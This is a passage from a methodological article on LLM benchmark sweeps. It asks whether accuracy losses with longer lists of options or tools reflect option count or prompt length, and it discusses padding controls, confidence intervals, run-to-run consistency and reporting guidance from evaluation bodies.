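Prompt length is harder to rule out as a cause when tool catalogues are larger. Anthropic reports that letting the model search for tools raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% in an internal test, and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. In an example from Anthropic's post, tool search replaces more than 50 tools and 72,000 tokens with a search tool and three to five relevant tools, which take up about 3,500 tokens. Anthropic lists the space that tool descriptions take up and the loss of accuracy beyond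 30 to 50 tools as separate problems, but these gains can't show how much each one contributes.

*Toollery* (2026) similarly compares a full catalogue with shortlists of 10 tools, and reports the number of tools, input tokens and accuracy together. On the Berkeley benchmark, however, the full-catalogue results come from DeepSeek V3.2 and the shortlist results from the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a better model could account for some or all of any gain.

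### Shorter descriptions, same number of tools

Compressing tool descriptions shortens the prompt without removing any tools. *TSCG* (Sakizli, 2026) tested a program that rewrites JSON descriptions as compact text. The following accuracies compare the compact text with the full JSON pasted into the prompt and with the model provider's own tool interface.

| Model | Tools | Provider's interface | Full JSON as text | Compressed text |
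|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 74.0% | 51.1% | 85.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43 | 90.0% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 55.5% | 45.7% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 70.0% | 55.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43 | 82.4% | 98.2% | 91.6% |

Compared with the full JSON, compression raised Claude's accuracy by 34 points with 16 tools and by 25 points with 43 tools. Each comparison used the same number of tools with and without compression, so having fewer options can't explain these gains. But the program also changes the format, wording and order of the descriptions, so the gains can't be attributed to length alone.

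The gains over the provider's interface also don't rise with the number of tokens saved. With 16 tools, GPT-5.2 gained 30 points with a prompt only 11% shorter, while Claude gained 11 points with one 50% shorter. If length were the main cause, Claude should have gained more, unless GPT-5.2 is far more sensitive to length.

The results for small models point even more clearly to format. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy with JSON fell from 69% with 10 tools to 50% with 20 and 24% with 50. With a lighter form of compression, it was 81%, 87% and 88%, so the longer lists did no visible harm once the descriptions were easier to read. When Sakizli compared compressed text with uncompressed text instead of JSON, four small models, including Gemma, scored 7 to 23 points lower with the compressed version. Their large gains over JSON therefore came from the change of format, and the additional shortening from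 compression lowered their accuracy.

Each small-model score comes from only 20 tasks, run three times, so the smaller differences are unreliable. Gemma's 45-point fall with JSON is much too large to dismiss, and in a plain sweep it would have looked like an effect of the number of tools or the length of the prompt. Padding the compressed prompt back to its original length would isolate the effect of length.

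## What should a report of an option-count sweep state?

A report should show what else changed as the list of options grew, and by how much. Omitting any of the following details could lead readers to make a specific mistake.

- Prompt length in tokens at every option count, with the tokenizer's name. Otherwise, nobody can tell how much longer the prompts became or build padding to match.
- Average tokens per option, with the range. A reader whose own options are much longer or shorter needs this to judge whether the curve applies.
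- Raw and chance-normalised accuracy. Users experience the raw score, but part of its fall comes from fewer lucky guesses.
- How the experimenter chose the distractors, and whether each list contains all the shorter ones. If the lists aren't nested, neighbouring points on the curve differ in which distractors they include as well as how many.
- The position of the correct option at each option count, and accuracy by position. A model that favours the top of the list loses accuracy as the list grows.
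- The exact filler text, where it goes, and every length and option count at which the experimenter tested it. Fillers of equal length can have very different effects.
- The number of truncated, skipped, failed and unparseable cases at each option count, and how the script scored them. These cases often become more common in longer prompts and can look like a loss of ability.
- Confidence intervals that treat the question as the unit. Thousands of trials on a few questions look more precise than they are.
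- Accuracy on each question as well as the average. An unchanged average can hide some questions getting harder while others get easier.

A short extra run can easily check some of these details. To check the chance level, Khan and colleagues gave Laya 12 options with meaningless names and no descriptions. The released and fine-tuned versions scored 8.5% and 9.3%, close to the 8.3% expected from guessing, so there was no sign that the prompt or the script revealed the answers. To check for a preferred position, they listed 12 identical options alongside unrelated text. The released version gave one position 2.2 times the probability it would have had under an equal split, but the test used only 120 texts, too few for a precise estimate.

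They also reran a 24-option question with short descriptions after raising the token limit from 192 to 768. None of the 468 results changed, as expected if the options already fitted. The same check on long descriptions would have exposed the truncation that Laya's built-in warning did not flag.

### Error bars for the right comparison

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) observed that error bars were "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer evaluations. Recent sweeps do better, but an interval is useful only if readers know what it covers. Lee and Son published two kinds of interval for each model. With 100 options from the full pool, A.X-4.0 had a chance-normalised score of 56%. The 95% interval over trials was 54% to 59%, and the interval over misspelled sentences was 38% to 74%.

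The narrow interval describes how much the score would change with new distractors and new orders for the same 30 sentences. The wide interval also allows for different misspelled sentences, so a general claim about spelling errors requires the wide interval. Lee and Son put the narrow intervals in their main results table and the wide ones in an appendix.

Testing on more questions narrows wide intervals. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA results, the intervals extended an average of 4.2 points either side of the score with 200 questions and 1.9 points with 1,000. Their table of padding results has no intervals, so changes of a point or two are hard to interpret.

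Comparing separate intervals can also mislead. A sweep reuses its questions, so the report should give an interval for the paired change in accuracy. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74% to 89%. A model that answers 87 correctly may be no better, because the intervals overlap. In a sweep, however, overlapping intervals don't rule out a clear change. A.X-4.0's intervals over sentences were 74% to 96% with 4 options and 65% to 90% with 10. They overlap heavily, but the fall could still be clear if most sentences became harder.

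The US standards agency NIST's report AI 800-3 recommends generalised linear mixed models, a type of regression that can handle this. The log-odds regression with random question terms is one such model. NIST applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method also estimates each question's difficulty.

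### Claims that each design supports

A sweep can be accurate and still not support the sentence written about it. The table gives example claims for the Korean task.

| Design | A claim it could support |
|---|---|
| Plain sweep | Accuracy falls as this list grows from 4 to 100 options. |
| Padding at 4 options | With 4 options, 2,128 tokens of this filler changed accuracy by less than 3 points. |
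| Length-matched comparison | In 2,400-token prompts, accuracy is lower with 100 options than with 4. |
| Crossed design | Adding options lowers accuracy more in 10,000-token prompts than in 2,500-token prompts. |

A length-matched comparison isolates the effect of option count only if the experimenter hasn't also made the distractors stronger or changed how easy the correct option is to recognise. A padding result applies only to the fillers, lengths and option counts tested. An author who extends it to longer prompts or longer lists should state the assumption this requires.

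Lee and Son's abstract goes further than their padding experiment. It says the tests suggest that "the main bottleneck is candidate ranking rather than context length." Their introduction is stronger still, and says that the padding controls "prove" the point. The abstract also mentions length-matched tests, but the paper describes only the padding experiment. A more accurate version would be:

> With 100 options from the full pool, adding 1,650 to 2,650 tokens of irrelevant text lowered three models' accuracy by at most 5 points, whereas increasing the number of options from 4 to 100 lowered it by 13 to 32 points. With easier distractors, English padding lowered two other models' accuracy by 19 and 48 points.

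This version is longer, but readers learn from it which models the conclusion fits and how much text the experimenters added. It also leaves open whether the three models would lose more from padding in other conditions. Lin and colleagues conclude more cautiously that context length alone "cannot fully explain" the fall, so length could still explain part of it.

### How the main studies compare

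The table covers the main experiments on lists of options, tools, documents and other items. A short list counts as padded to full length if its prompt is at least as long as the prompt with the longest list.

| Study | Tokens at each N | Short list padded to full length | Visible neutral filler | Interaction of count and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Son | Yes, with tokenizer | Two of four fillers, easy pool only | Prose, among others | Padded at every N, but no test |
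| Lin and colleagues | In one control; main sweep only at N = 160 | No, about half the added length at most | Yes, but it describes itself as irrelevant | No test |
| Khan and colleagues | For some settings | No padding | No filler | No test |
| Zhan and colleagues | Yes, with tokenizer | No padding | No filler | No test |
| Levy and colleagues | Same length at every N | Yes, by extending documents | No, text from the same pages | One length per question |
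| Liu | Fixed lengths | Yes | Yes | Rivals multiply with length |
| Chen and colleagues | Average per item | No, longer items instead | Yes, but labelled as irrelevant | Separate correlations at each N |

No study in the table satisfies all four columns, but some gaps would be easy to fill. If Lee and Son published the numbers behind their padding graph, other researchers could estimate the interaction without running a model again. Lin and colleagues would only have to report how many options their padded prompts contained.

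### When the claim is about reliability

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model is right consistently. If it answers question i correctly with probability p_i, then over k independent runs

average accuracy = average of p_i

expected share of questions right in every run = average of p_i^k

Suppose one model is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest, while another has a 70% chance of getting each question right. Both average 70%, but over five runs, the first is right every time on 70% of the questions and the second on 17%.

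Khan and colleagues showed the same questions to several versions of Laya in 24 random orders, with 12 options each time:

| Version of Laya | Average accuracy | Right in every order | Wrong in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 73.8% | 54% | 14% |
| Released, typed-decisions version | 74.0% | 61% | 17% |
| Fine-tuned | 92.7% | 86% | 3% |
| Fine-tuned, options kept separate | 92.2% | 92% | 8% |

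The two released versions have almost the same average accuracy, but one answers 7 percentage points more of the questions correctly in every option order. In the last version, the options can't attend to each other, so their order doesn't affect the answer. Its average accuracy is half a point lower than the ordinary fine-tuned version's, but it answers 6 points more of the questions correctly in every order. Someone choosing a model by average accuracy would miss both differences.

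Length can reduce consistency even when it leaves average accuracy unchanged. For example, a model might always answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and always get the other 20 wrong. If padding makes 10 questions from each group come out right half the time, average accuracy is still 80%, but the model is reliably right on only 70 questions. An equivalence test on the average would find no effect of length, and an experimenter might then wrongly blame option count for all the inconsistency in long lists. To avoid this mistake, the padded short list needs as many repeats as the long list.

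Another reason the number of repeats must be equal at every option count is that the share of questions answered correctly in all k runs falls as k rises. Ten runs at N = 100 and five at N = 4 would therefore exaggerate the loss of reliability.

A report should also say what changed between runs. Repeating an identical prompt measures randomness in the model's output. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this randomness can persist even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise it. Reordering the options measures sensitivity to position, and drawing new distractors measures sensitivity to which wrong options appear. Lee and Son's trials changed the order and the distractors together, so they can't show which change made an answer unstable.

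Reordering is harder to test thoroughly in long lists. Four options have 24 possible orders, and an experimenter can try them all. A hundred options have about 10^158, so "right in every order" can only mean right in every order sampled.

### What official guidance asks for

NAAIMES is an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, with ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. In July 2026, it published guidance on automated evaluations, including multiple-choice tests. The network asks evaluators to define what they are measuring, report uncertainty, run several trials per question, and record the prompt templates and model settings, but it doesn't ask them to report prompt length.

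Token counts appear in the guidance only as an example of what logs can contain. But NAAIMES tells evaluators to keep full logs, including everything the model received, so an evaluator who follows this advice could calculate the length of every prompt afterwards. Readers of the report could do so only if the evaluator also published the prompts or the token counts.

One of its broader recommendations does apply to sweeps. Evaluators should measure the components of an ability separately, or at least avoid mixing them into the ability they want to test. This recommendation concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If a benchmark is presented as a test of how well models choose among many options, but its scores also depend on how well they handle long prompts, the scores don't isolate the ability to choose. For more on the subject, NAAIMES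 cites *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review of construct validity in language model benchmarks.

ISED asks evaluators to disclose their methods, prompts, model settings and confidence intervals, but doesn't mention prompt length. It also recommends withholding part of a dataset so that future models can't train on it. Evaluators who do this can still publish token counts, because a model can't learn the answers from them.

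In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments in early 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In a separate list of open questions, NIST says that many reports ignore uncertainty and other factors needed for accurate comparison. It also says that validity depends on the evaluation's context and the claim being made, as well as on the measuring instrument. For an option-count sweep, asking for the prompt length at every tested condition would turn that principle into a requirement evaluators can check.

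### Are full controls worth the cost?

Controls increase the number of tokens a model has to read. On the easier Korean prompts, a plain sweep with 4, 20 and 100 options uses about 3,260 tokens per question. Padding the 4-option prompt to the length of the 100-option prompt adds 2,390 tokens, or 73%. The eight-cell crossed design described earlier, with prompts of up to 10,000 tokens, uses 38,750 tokens per question, about 12 times as many as the plain sweep.

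At a hypothetical price of $2 per million input tokens, 1,000 questions would cost about $7 with the plain sweep, $11 with the padded condition and $78 with the crossed design. Collecting twenty answers per question would raise those figures to roughly $130, $230 and $1,550, excluding the tokens the model writes. Tool lists are more expensive even with one answer per request. At 950 tokens per tool, padding a 4-tool prompt to the length of a 100-tool prompt would cost about $190 for 1,000 requests.

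The resources a crossed design takes are a good reason not to require one of everyone. NAAIMES advises evaluators to begin with small runs and to balance the number of questions and trials against their budget, but it doesn't say what those with few resources should do first. For a sweep, counting tokens should come first because it takes almost no effort. The next most useful step is to add one padded condition, preferably on the shortest list where the model still makes a fair number of mistakes, so that a drop in accuracy can show. A crossed design is worth running when the author wants to say how the effect of option count changes with prompt length.

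The other objection is that many deployers, such as the company choosing between 20 and 100 categories, need only the total effect. NAAIMES recommends test conditions that resemble real use. The objection is right for a company that tests its own prompts and makes no claim about the cause. For that company, a plain sweep is the better experiment, and extra money should go towards more questions.

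The objection is weaker for published results. Readers will apply them to lists with longer or shorter options, and a padded condition would help them judge how much the difference in length matters. An author who recommends a fix on the grounds that it addresses the cause also needs controls.

Lin and colleagues split a list of 160 passages into small groups, had Llama-3.1-8B choose one passage from each, and repeated the process with the winners until one remained. Accuracy rose from 57.5% with one model call per question to 71.0% with 42. Each of the 42 calls had fewer options and a shorter prompt, so the gain could come from either change. A company willing to pay for 42 calls can adopt the method without knowing which change helped. If it would rather keep one call and shorten the passages, it needs to know how much of the accuracy loss comes from prompt length.
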